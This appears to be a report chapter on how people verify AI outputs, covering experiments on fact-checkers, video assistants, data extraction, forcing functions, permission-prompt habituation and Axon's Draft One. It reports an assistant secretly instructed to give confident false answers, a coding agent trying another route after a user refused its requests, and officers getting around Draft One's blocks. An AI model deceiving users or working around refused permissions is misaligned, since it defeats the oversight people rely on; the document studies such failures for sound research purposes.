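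A reasonable argument for showing the verdict anyway is that readers will make fewer mistakes if they follow an AI checker that is more accurate than they are. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the DeepMind fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But a reader who copied every verdict would catch none of the checker's mistakes, and in many workplaces people review AI outputs precisely to catch those.

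Jain and colleagues combined the fact-checker's verdicts with human judgment. They accepted the verdict when the fact-checker was confident, and otherwise took a majority vote among raters who saw the evidence but not the verdict. This method was correct 91.3% of the time. It depends on the fact-checker being less confident when it is wrong, because no person reviews its confident verdicts.

The advantage of showing evidence may not last. In a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at the task, and those without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. The display with the reasoning, verdict and confidence score now lowered accuracy even when right and wrong verdicts were counted together. The raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the system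 added little beyond its verdict. This applies to searching the web, which people can learn to do well. A doctor who gets better at checking notes against a recording still has to find the right ten seconds, so a link to them should keep saving her time.

### Checking against a recording

Recordings are harder to skim than text. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people can ask an AI system about a video instead of watching it. Their results cover 917 people in the United States and Britain, who answered 8,253 questions. In each of three rounds, participants had three videos and three questions about facts in them, such as what thieves dropped during the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. The videos were less than a minute long for some participants and one to five minutes long for others.

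One group had only the videos. Another also had an assistant based on Google's Gemini, which could process the videos and was usually right. A third had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the last round the researchers secretly told it to give wrong answers confidently. Their instructions included a sample answer that cited an exact time in a video and then gave a false number. The assistant was wrong about 90% of the time in that round.

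The results depended on whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer:

- Among those who hadn't, only about 20% of answers were correct with the deceiving assistant. This was 29 points lower than in the video-only group for short videos and 32 points lower for long ones.
- Among those who had, accuracy was 9 points lower for short videos and 5 points lower for long ones.

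This comparison overstates how much watching protected people. According to the logs, about half of the questions in the second category came from people who watched the relevant part and never asked the assistant, so they never saw its false answer. If they did as well as the video-only group, those who watched and did ask lost about 19 points for short videos and 10 for long ones. People also chose whether to watch, and more careful people may have been more likely to watch. Watching probably helps a good deal, but some people seem to have believed the assistant over what they had seen, or forgotten what they had seen by the time they answered.

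A few participants became suspicious. In the last round with short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video for 15.7% of questions when the assistant was deceiving, against 7.9% when it was helpful. For long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. People therefore have some ability to spot doubtful answers, but most still didn't check. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every group, including among people who had relied on the deceiving assistant without watching the video.

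Two rounds of good answers had given participants a reason to trust the assistant, just as a real product that is usually right would. Møller and colleagues point out that their results reflect this history, so an assistant that was wrong from the start might have fooled fewer people. But an assistant that switches from almost always right to almost always wrong also gives people more chances to notice than one that makes an occasional mistake.

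### Reviewers who do this for a living

The experiments so far have used paid volunteers who had little reason to care about the answers. Systematic reviews of medical research offer a more realistic test. Reviewers extract details such as sample sizes, doses and outcomes from each study. AI systems can do this extraction, and a second person commonly checks the result against the original paper.

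In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing reviews, using 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies. Either versions of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, or people did everything. Errors remained in 9.0% of the data from the AI-assisted process and 11.0% from the human one, with major errors in 2.5% and 2.7%. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missing items were the most common error in both, as one would expect if reviewers mainly check what is on the page.

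These are good results for the process as a whole, but they aren't detection rates. To get one, we'd also need the number of errors before the person looked. If the AI system had been wrong on 15% of the data, the reviewers would have caught 40% of its errors. If it had been wrong on 10%, they would have caught only 10%. (Both figures assume that reviewers introduced no new errors.)

AI error rates vary too much between projects for us to estimate the missing rate from other studies. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports that 98.2% of the data the model extracted was correct, over nearly 118,000 data points. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, 73% of extractions were accurate on average and 13% were incorrect, with the rest mostly incomplete or missing. Of the cost data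 extractions, 25% were incorrect.

Checking also accounts for most of the time still needed when a model does the work. In the Claude 3.7 project, the model alone took 4.5 minutes per article, the model with human verification took 64.5 minutes, and people working without the model took about 240. A reviewer therefore spent about an hour on each article, far longer than anyone in the experiments spent on a judgment. Once the tool has a good record, a manager who wants to cut costs has an obvious reason to reduce that time.

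A planned study could provide a detection rate. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for extracting data from 100 clinical trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and having a person verify it. The researchers plan to grade the errors that remain after verification and to examine the model's output from before it. However, they will look for errors only where the AI-assisted and human-only teams disagree, so they will count a model's mistake as correct if the reviewer misses it and the human-only team makes the same one.

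### From the laboratory to real use

Detection rates in practice could differ from those in the experiments. The participants were mostly crowdworkers in sessions of 15 to 30 minutes. A doctor knows more about the subject and may be responsible for the note, so she could do better, but she may also be tired and have other patients waiting. Many of the errors were artificial, and some would stand out far more than a natural mistake such as a slightly wrong dose. The comparisons between displays are probably more reliable than the rates, because these conditions were the same for every group within an experiment.

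The high error rates in these experiments are harder to dismiss. The AI was wrong on 30% of answers in the CSIRO experiment and 50% in the one by Kim and colleagues, while a good extraction tool can now be wrong on less than 2%. If readers given three paragraphs kept the same habits at an error rate of 2%, they would reject one or two wrong answers and about 16 right ones out of every 100. They would soon learn that most of their rejections were mistaken and reject fewer answers, so they would probably miss more errors too.

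## What happens when the interface forces or slows the check

Because most readers don't open sources, some designers require them to open one before they can continue. This almost certainly gets more sources opened, but readers may not compare the source with the statement, and they may look less carefully over the months. Most experiments on deliberately slowing users down last an hour or less, and few involve a source, so some of the evidence has to come from computer security and airport screening.

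### Seven kinds of friction

Each kind of friction acts on particular factors in the chain and leaves the software with a different record of what the user did.

| Friction | Factor it acts on | What the software can record | How to satisfy it without verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before accepting | *d*, by giving time to think | Seconds on the page | Answer an email and come back |
| Prompt to read the source first | *o* | Whether the user then opens the source | Dismiss the prompt |
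| Source that the user must open | *o* | Opening, scrolling, seconds of audio played | Open it and look away |
| Own answer before the AI's | *o* and *d* | The user's answer and any later change | Type something short, then copy the AI |
| Minimum amount of editing | *c* | Number of characters changed | Swap a few harmless words |
| Attestation | *o* and *d*, indirectly, through responsibility | A signature and its time | Sign |
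| Seeded error | *d*, and *o* indirectly | Whether the user caught the planted mistake | Learn what planted mistakes look like |

None of these improves *r* or *l*. If a link leads to the wrong passage, a user who has to open it will read the wrong passage.

Software can't detect whether a reader has compared a statement with its source. It can record that time passed, a page opened or some text changed, but all of these can happen without any verification. Deliberately planted errors are the exception, because the designers know in advance what a careful reader would do.

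Some tools can require users to edit a minimum amount of a draft before accepting it. Draft One, Axon's tool for police reports, offers such a setting. A reader who has checked the draft and found it correct must still change something, which is pointless work and may introduce mistakes. Attestations, in which readers confirm that they checked the draft, mostly work by making it clear who is responsible for an error. Court orders that require lawyers to certify their citations are based on the same idea.

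A stricter interface requires users to open the source and mark the words that support the statement. This is harder to fake than just opening the source, provided that the system hasn't already highlighted those words.

### Waiting, and answering first

Medicine and aviation used steps like these long before chatbots. A checklist or a diagnostic "time-out" interrupts a quick judgment to make the person think. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function.

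*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in the photo. The photo worked much like a source beside the output, because anyone who looked carefully could see the ingredient the AI had missed.

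Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
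| Right ingredient when the AI was right (computed) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. It also seems to have lowered the share by about five points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't say whether answering first works better than just waiting.

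The benefit was also uneven. Among people who scored high on a short questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Participants who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so user ratings are a poor way to choose between such designs.

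Later experiments are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks. For each task, an AI system produced a plan and a draft from material such as product reviews or meeting minutes. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

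The group that considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than the group that considered changes, but neither differed significantly from the group that answered no forced questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no forced questions. The paper's abstract presents the assumptions questions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but they reduced it only in comparison with the questions about changes.

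A likely weakness is that the questions were about the AI's plan, so people could answer them without checking the plan against the material. In separate interviews with 12 people, though, participants often went back to the material while answering, including some who had barely looked at it before. A good question about an output may therefore raise *o* even if the interface doesn't require people to open the source.

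Hiding part of an AI's explanation seems to be a poor way to make readers think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Participants who saw only part of the explanation for the AI's suggestion, and had to work out the rest, accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw no explanation but more than those who saw all of it. In tasks like these, a full explanation may give people what they need to check the answer.

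### Prompts to read first

In 2020 Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, if they hadn't opened it on Twitter. They could still share it unread. A few months later the company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that openings before sharing had risen by 33%. It also said that some people decided not to share the article after opening it.

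This is good evidence that a prompt people can dismiss may raise *o*. But Twitter gave relative increases without the rates themselves. If 10% of people had opened the article before, a 40% increase would raise that to 14%, and most people would still be sharing articles unread. Twitter also didn't measure whether people understood what they opened, so the result isn't evidence about *d*. Twitter wanted people to pause before spreading an article, and a quick look might achieve that, but a doctor who looks at a transcript just as quickly could easily miss the wrong dose.

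### Making people open or mark the source

The obvious experiment is to give reviewers AI statements with known errors, require half of the reviewers to open or mark the source passage, and count the errors each group catches. Very few published trials, even from 2025 and 2026, come close to this design, and the nearest ones are small.

KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes an interface for AI search that interrupts the reader at individual sentences. It suggests a way each sentence might be distorted and prompts the reader to verify it, without indicating whether it is true. In a study with 16 people, participants filtered out distorted claims better with this interface than with the comparison interface, but using it took more time and mental effort. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* also says that the design builds lasting habits of checking, but it would take a longer study to establish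 that.

*VArify* (2026), a tool for questions about food science, shows users a graph of the retrieved information and hides the answer until they click a button. In a small user test, one participant studied the graph before revealing the answer, as the designers had hoped. Another found the order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the button. The graph also comes with a summary written by a language model, which may leave out or distort part of the evidence. Users can reveal the answer after reading only this summary, in which case they would be checking one AI output against another.

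The most important number for compulsory checking is the value of *d* when people must open the source, and it is largely unknown. In the CSIRO experiment, people who opened the article or the retrieved paragraphs caught roughly three quarters of the errors, but they had only 15 answers to judge and knew that judging them was their whole task.

### Whether people keep checking

People can get used to a warning quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at repeated computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. It dropped less when the warning's appearance changed each time.

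*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people notice a change in a pop-up they have seen many times. Participants responded to the same pop-up repeatedly before the text in one of its fields changed. With an ordinary pop-up, the share of people who responded to the change after a long run of repetitions was about a third of the share after a short run. Some designs that drew attention to the field also lost their effect with repetition. Repetition did not detectably reduce responses when people had to interact with the changing text itself, for example by typing it out.

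This suggests that a doctor should do something with the words in the source, such as typing the dose she hears in the recording, instead of clicking "I have listened". The software could then compare her entry with the draft. This would help even if she typed as absently as Bainbridge's operators logged their readings, because entering the right dose would trigger an alert when the draft had the wrong one. Nobody seems to have tested such a design over months of use.

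#### Permission prompts

Many AI coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, and one session can produce hundreds of requests. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. The company said that people pay less attention as the approvals mount up, though the approval rate alone doesn't show this, since most of the requests may be harmless. It introduced an "auto mode" in which a model screens the requests instead.

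Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it stayed within the limit.

Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't show the user what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. A source link that opens at the top of a 60-page record has a similar defect, because the user can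 open it as required but can't easily judge whether the record supports the AI's output.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. This could be sensible when users can see the agent working, but a reader of a finished note has much less to alert them to a wrong sentence.

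#### Code review

The best evidence on how checking changes over time comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. The agent proposes a change, and a person approves it, asks for revisions or comments on particular lines. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 such reviews. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of line-by-line comments fell by 22%.

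Better agents could produce the same pattern, since better code deserves more approvals. But the researchers found that approval tracked how many reviews a person had done, not the date, and that the typical change did not become smaller. Approval of code written by people in the same projects also fell over the period. Reviewers may still have learned which tasks agents do well and given them those, which would also increase approvals and reduce comments. The time to complete a review more than tripled, but the researchers think the code spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

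We have no count of the faults that reviewers missed, so the study shows that people object less as they gain experience but only suggests that they notice fewer faults.

More checking may not keep people's performance from declining. In *Althea* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, one group explored the evidence with the system and another read its summaries. The exploring group used more verification strategies in both waves of the study, but scores fell by similar amounts in the two groups between waves (26 and 28 percentage points). Scores fell by 9 points in the control group and held steady among people who had searched for themselves.

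### Why better AI makes checking harder

Besides becoming habituated to frequent prompts, people can miss more when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, roughly as an airport screener looks for a weapon. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see when they were rarer.

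In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people's threshold for reporting a target had risen, while their ability to tell whether one was present stayed about the same. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better threshold afterward, while targets were rare.

A shift like this is partly rational. Suppose that a share *p* of statements is wrong. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, a reader should call a statement wrong only if what she sees is more likely under an error than under a correct statement by a factor of at least

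(1 − p) / p × (cost of rejecting a right statement / cost of missing a wrong one).

This factor rises as *p* falls. The table below applies the formula to a reader with a sensitivity of 2, about that of the full-article group in the CSIRO experiment.

| Statements that are wrong | Cost of a missed error, compared with a wrong rejection | Errors caught | Errors left in 10,000 statements | Right statements rejected |
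|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | The same | 72% | about 850 | about 540 |
| 2% | The same | 17% | about 165 | about 16 |
| 2% | 20 times as high | 71% | about 60 | about 720 |

With the better tool, the same reader catches 17% of the errors instead of 72%, though she is no lazier or less able. The final text is still much better, with about 165 errors instead of 850. But her review now removes only about 35 errors from 10,000 statements, so it adds little to what the tool achieves alone. This is a problem for a hospital that relies on her to catch rare, serious mistakes, because her review is the part of the system that has weakened most.

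She can keep catching 71% of errors if she treats a missed error as 20 times worse than a needless objection. She then rejects about 720 correct statements to catch 142 wrong ones, so five out of six objections are mistaken. It would be hard to keep that up for months, especially with a manager questioning the need for so much checking. A better tool's remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, which would lower her sensitivity.

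Wolfe's miss rates come from pictures and may not carry over to reading, but the reasoning about the criterion applies to both.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports have dealt with rare targets for decades by inserting fake ones. Threat image projection is software in the X-ray machine that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should press a button, as she would for a real threat. Whether she presses it or lets the bag go, she then sees a message that the item was a test and whether she caught it. The method makes targets more common, gives screeners immediate feedback and provides a detection rate for them, which couldn't be calculated from the few real threats they catch.

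In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined whether these detection rates were fair to individual screeners. They concluded that employers should combine data over a long period and use a large, representative library of threats. They also recommended allowing for each image's difficulty, which depends heavily on the angle of the object and the clutter in the bag.

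The data can also show when attention fails. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) followed baggage screeners for four months. Screeners caught fewer projected threats during longer shifts when many bags came through, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes of these shifts. An employer could use such a result to decide how long people should work.

Neither study shows that projected threats make screeners better at finding real ones. Real weapons are so rare that any improvement is hard to measure, and a screener could learn the library's pictures without getting better at spotting an unfamiliar bomb. The case for using projected threats to measure detection is therefore stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

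#### Seeded errors in documents

The same method would let a hospital estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. If a doctor catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60%. If she also catches 12 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 20 in total (12 / 0.6), of which she missed 8. Programmers have used this calculation since the 1970s to estimate how many faults remain in a program. It assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

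Fifty planted errors is still a small sample, and the true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 46% to 74%. At one planted error a week, collecting that sample would take about a year. A hospital could get a useful figure for a whole department much sooner than for any one doctor.

The kind of error planted matters at least as much as the number. To test verification, a planted error has to read as naturally as "no masses found", so that the doctor can catch it only by checking the recording. An absurd sentence only tests whether the doctor is proofreading. Good planted errors would copy mistakes the tool really makes, such as a changed dose or a remark credited to the wrong speaker.

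Planted errors are also dangerous because a wrong dose that nobody catches could reach a pharmacist, whereas a projected gun disappears from the screen. The software has to remove every planted error before anyone can sign, copy or export the note, even if the doctor closes the window halfway through. This is a strong reason to use practice notes instead. Wolfe's result suggests that a few minutes with error-filled notes and immediate feedback, repeated regularly, might restore the criterion without risk to patients. But doctors would know they were being tested, so the results would be a poor measure of how carefully they check ordinary notes.

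Planted errors may also reduce users' trust in the tool, as Bainbridge feared. That would be an improvement for a reader who had trusted it too much. It would be worse if she dismissed a real error as another test.

### What friction costs

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, measured the downsides of six kinds of friction. Twenty-four people wrote short paragraphs with each kind, with an ordinary chatbot, and with no AI. In one version, participants had to write a prompt of at least 20 words and got a reply about half as long. In another, the reply was visible for only 15 seconds at a time. In a third, people had to hold down four keys at the corners of the keyboard to see it.

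Writing a paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word rule. All six kinds of friction increased the workload and made writing slower than it was without AI. If a checking procedure has the same effect, using AI won't save the user any time.

Participants also found ways around the rules. One padded prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in text the model had written earlier. Both would have appeared to comply in a log that recorded only prompt length. Frustration varied a lot with the design, rising most with the 20-word rule and the 15-second timer, and least when people had to write their own tentative answer before seeing the AI's.

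People felt more ownership of what they wrote with each of the six frictions. They also remembered it better with most of them, though not with the one they found least frustrating. Remembering a note may help someone notice a mistake in it later, but Chen and Gero did not test whether anyone caught errors.

If a doctor signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day, each with 40 statements, and every statement has a ten-second clip, listening to all the clips would take more than two hours. Few clinics could spare that time, and if doctors were required to listen, most would probably let the clips play while doing something else.

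### Saving friction for the claims that need it

The alternative is to force a check on only some statements. If six statements in each note need a check, the doctor's listening time drops to 20 minutes a day. Targeting can also counter the problem of rare errors. Suppose 2% of statements are wrong, and the system can flag a tenth of the statements, containing half of the errors. Then 10% of the flagged statements are wrong, and the doctor finds errors often enough to stay alert. Only about 1% of the unflagged statements are wrong, but they contain the other half of the errors, and she now has less reason to look at them.

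*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that targeted friction can have effects beyond where it was intended. In the study, 100 people answered multiple-choice questions on four subjects and could click a button to see a language model's answer. In the friction group, people who had beaten the model on a short quiz in a subject faced an extra step in that subject. A second button showed how well they and the model were likely to do and asked them to confirm that they wanted to see the answer.

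People who were given an extra click, along with messages about the model's weak subjects, looked at its answers less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. But they also looked less often in biology, where the extra click never appeared. The model's help was most valuable in biology, because it was right about 90% of the time while participants averaged 67%. Participants thought it would get only 55–60% of the biology questions right. They may have generalised from the messages about its weak subjects, but because the messages came with the extra click, we can't tell which changed their behaviour.

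This friction slowed people's access to the AI's answer, not their access to a source. Forcing doctors to check doses could help by making them more suspicious of the whole note, but it could equally lead them to assume that statements without a forced check are safe.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one group saw red highlighting on words the model was unsure of. They agreed with the AI on 73% of answers, compared with 67% for people who saw no highlighting, but were no more accurate. Some said the colours showed them where to check. The unhighlighted text may have looked more reliable than it was, especially since language models are often confident when they are wrong.

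That makes a model's own uncertainty a risky basis for deciding what people have to check. A rule based on stakes avoids this problem because it applies however confident the model is. In a clinical note, the interface could require a check on every drug, dose and allergy, and on every statement with no source passage, such as "no masses found". For AI agents, *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes asking for extra confirmation when an action would be hard to undo. The equivalent for documents would be to require more checking before a note leaves the clinic than before the doctor saves it as a draft.

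Rules of this kind will miss some serious errors, because a harmless-looking sentence about a patient's home life can matter a great deal in some cases. A clinic can estimate how many they miss by sending a small random sample of unflagged statements for the same compulsory check and comparing the error rates of flagged and unflagged statements.

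## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One, Axon's report-writing program for police, combines most of the kinds of friction described above. It drafts an officer's account of an incident from her body camera's audio, and she edits and signs it. The signed report helps a prosecutor decide whether to bring charges, and the officer may have to defend it in court a year or more later. People who handle the case after her often don't look at the recording. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a year-long trial of body cameras in London, where officers said that prosecutors and other investigators were often unable to view the footage. The officer's review may therefore be the only time that anyone compares the draft with what happened.

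### From microphone to signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (May 2026 version) describes how an officer produces a draft report. When she stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can request a draft. She picks one or more recordings, then enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. She also picks a length, from about 200 to 800 words. The program suggests details that the transcript may lack, which she can type or dictate. A language model then writes the narrative.

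The model works from the transcript, not the video, so it can't describe anything nobody mentioned. Axon therefore advises officers to say what they see, repeat what people tell them and translate foreign languages aloud. This gets more of the incident into the transcript, but it makes the officer a source for her own report. If she says "he's reaching for something" and the draft repeats it, the audio supports the sentence even if the man was only scratching his leg, and someone would have to watch the video to find out.

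Details that the officer types or dictates while requesting the draft are harder to check, because Axon's system doesn't store them. The log records only that she added some. If her department allows it, she can also request a draft without selecting a recording, and then nobody can check the narrative against anything. In the chain, *r* is zero for such statements, unless a recording of the incident covers them.

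The officer then sees a preview and either discards it or inserts it into an editor, where most of the safeguards apply. She submits the finished report to a supervisor inside Axon's system or copies the text into another company's system, depending on which software her department uses.

### What each safeguard proves

| Safeguard | Setting | What an officer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| [INSERT] gaps | Always on | Replace or delete the bracketed text |
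| Absurd planted errors | Optional | Delete them |
| Minimum change of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of words | Optional, and may only produce a warning | Add, delete or move enough words |
| Typed signature | Always on, with adjustable wording | Type her name |
| Footage and transcript beside the text | Available to users with permission to view them | Nothing |
| Block on felonies and arrests | On by default | Enter a lesser charge and no arrest |

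The [INSERT] brackets mark where the audio lacks information required for the narrative. They are a sensible response to omissions, which source links can't catch, but they cover only the omissions that the model flags. An officer can't submit the report while a bracket remains, but she can fill it from memory or delete it, so a report without brackets isn't proof that the missing information was added correctly.

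#### Absurd errors

A department can have Draft One add absurd sentences to the draft after the officer inserts it. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". The officer can't submit or copy the narrative until she has removed all of these sentences. This keeps the planted errors out of signed reports, but she can find them by skimming the draft without playing the recording, so the feature tests proofreading rather than verification.

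Inserting absurd errors into Draft One reports also gives the department less information than airport screeners' employers get from fake threats projected onto X-ray images. Every submitted report has passed the check, even if the officer missed an inserted mention of a squirrel at first and had to look again. The log entries that Axon lists for Draft One cover requests, signatures and changes of settings, but not failed attempts to submit, so a department can't use them to calculate a detection rate, even for the absurd errors.

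AI-written police reports occasionally contain absurd errors. In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software when it produced a report claiming that an officer had turned into a frog, according to the technology blog Techdirt. The microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Anyone who read the report would catch that error, and an officer used to looking for absurd errors might catch it sooner. But if the film had been a crime drama and the microphone had picked up the line "I've got a gun", the resulting sentence would have looked ordinary in a police report. Only someone who remembered the scene well or played the recording would have known that no suspect said it.

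#### Minimum changes

An officer can easily meet the minimum change without checking anything. Axon counts words that she moves, even unaltered ones. In a 400-word draft with a 10% threshold, moving or deleting one 40-word paragraph would probably be enough. Removing absurd errors doesn't count, but text that replaces an [INSERT] gap does, so an officer who fills in a few gaps at length may reach the threshold without reading the sentences between them.

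#### The signature

Before submitting the report or copying the whole draft, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail. The default wording adds that she believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". This refers only to her memory, so she can sign truthfully without having opened the recording. An officer who copies text into another company's system can copy up to half the draft before signing, at most 250 characters at a time.

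#### Access to the recording

One version of Draft One shows the footage and transcript next to the narrative, and in the other the officer opens them by clicking a camera icon. Axon's guide describes no links from individual sentences to moments in the recording, so she has to find the relevant moment herself.

When a department creates a new user role in Axon's system, users in that role can't view video or images or hear audio by default. They can read transcripts, and Axon notes that they can still use Draft One. They could compare the draft with the transcript but would have no way to notice a transcription error. Most departments presumably let patrol officers view their own footage, but an administrator has to turn on that permission.

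#### Blocked incidents

By default, Draft One won't write reports about felonies or incidents that led to an arrest. This resembles the stakes-based rules discussed in the previous section, but the tool withholds the draft instead of requiring a closer check. Departments can lift the block, which also depends on what the officer enters. If an officer enters a felony, is refused, and tries again with a misdemeanor, the log will show both requests, but someone has to review it to notice the change.

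Defaults like these probably matter more in policing than in large hospitals or law firms, because many police agencies will use the program largely as delivered. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, about three quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few technical staff.

### Missing drafts

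Researchers need the AI drafts to find out how well officers correct them. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police records, emails and Axon's manuals. It found that the program saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the model had written, or whether a false statement came from the model or the officer.

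Axon deliberately chose not to keep the AI drafts. A senior product manager told police that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for departments and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the AI drafts to an officer's own drafts in a word processor, which nobody expects her to keep. The comparison is weak because an officer's own drafts show only her thinking, whereas the AI draft is the only record of what she had to check.

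Departments also had trouble identifying which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a disclosure in every AI-assisted report, so it could search for that wording, and it found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months. EFF also reports that Axon told a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

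#### What the law now requires

California changed its law in October 2025 with SB 524. Penal Code section 13663 now requires a report written wholly or partly by AI to say so and to name the program. The officer must sign that she reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct", which goes further than Axon's default wording about her recollection. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, and must also keep a record of who used the program and which footage went into the draft.

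Utah acted earlier but requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, requires a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have read and reviewed the report for accuracy, but it doesn't require departments to keep drafts.

An officer can comply with either law without playing the recording. California requires a record of which footage the program used, but not of whether anyone watched it. The California law helps people check reports mainly by preserving the first draft, which defence lawyers and researchers can compare with the final report and the recording.

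Axon's guide gives December 2025 as the release date for a feature that keeps original drafts. The feature is off by default, so a California department has to switch it on. It saves the draft from before the officer inserted it, without the absurd errors or the officer's edits. One option deletes each draft along with its recording, and Axon warns departments not to use it if they keep reports longer than recordings. Axon also now offers a department-wide report on Draft One use, which EFF had found missing in 2025.

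Some prosecutors have gone further than the legislators. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any narrative produced with AI's help.

### How accurate the transcripts are

Draft One's narrative can only be as good as the transcript, unless the officer corrects it. *AI vs. human transcription* compared AI transcripts of 176 body-camera videos from a large American police department with versions that people had edited. The videos came from 73 incidents and totaled about 23 hours. The AI transcripts contained many of the same words but were noticeably less accurate about who said them, especially when several people were talking.

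Attributing words to the wrong speaker is a serious weakness in a police report, and the transcript beside the narrative will repeat the mistake. Unlike most people who check AI outputs, an officer who was there may remember who spoke, but if she doesn't, she has to play the clip.

Newer systems also analyse the video, but they make similar mistakes. Mustafa and Husain tested four on 27 published British recordings totalling 118 minutes. The system that did best on most measures attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. Police haven't used this system, and the researchers describe the recordings as a stress test, with more severe incidents and more edited footage than officers usually deal with, so we can infer little about Draft One's error rates from these results. The system's design is more useful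 for checking, though, because it gives every event and utterance a start and end time that a reviewer could jump to.

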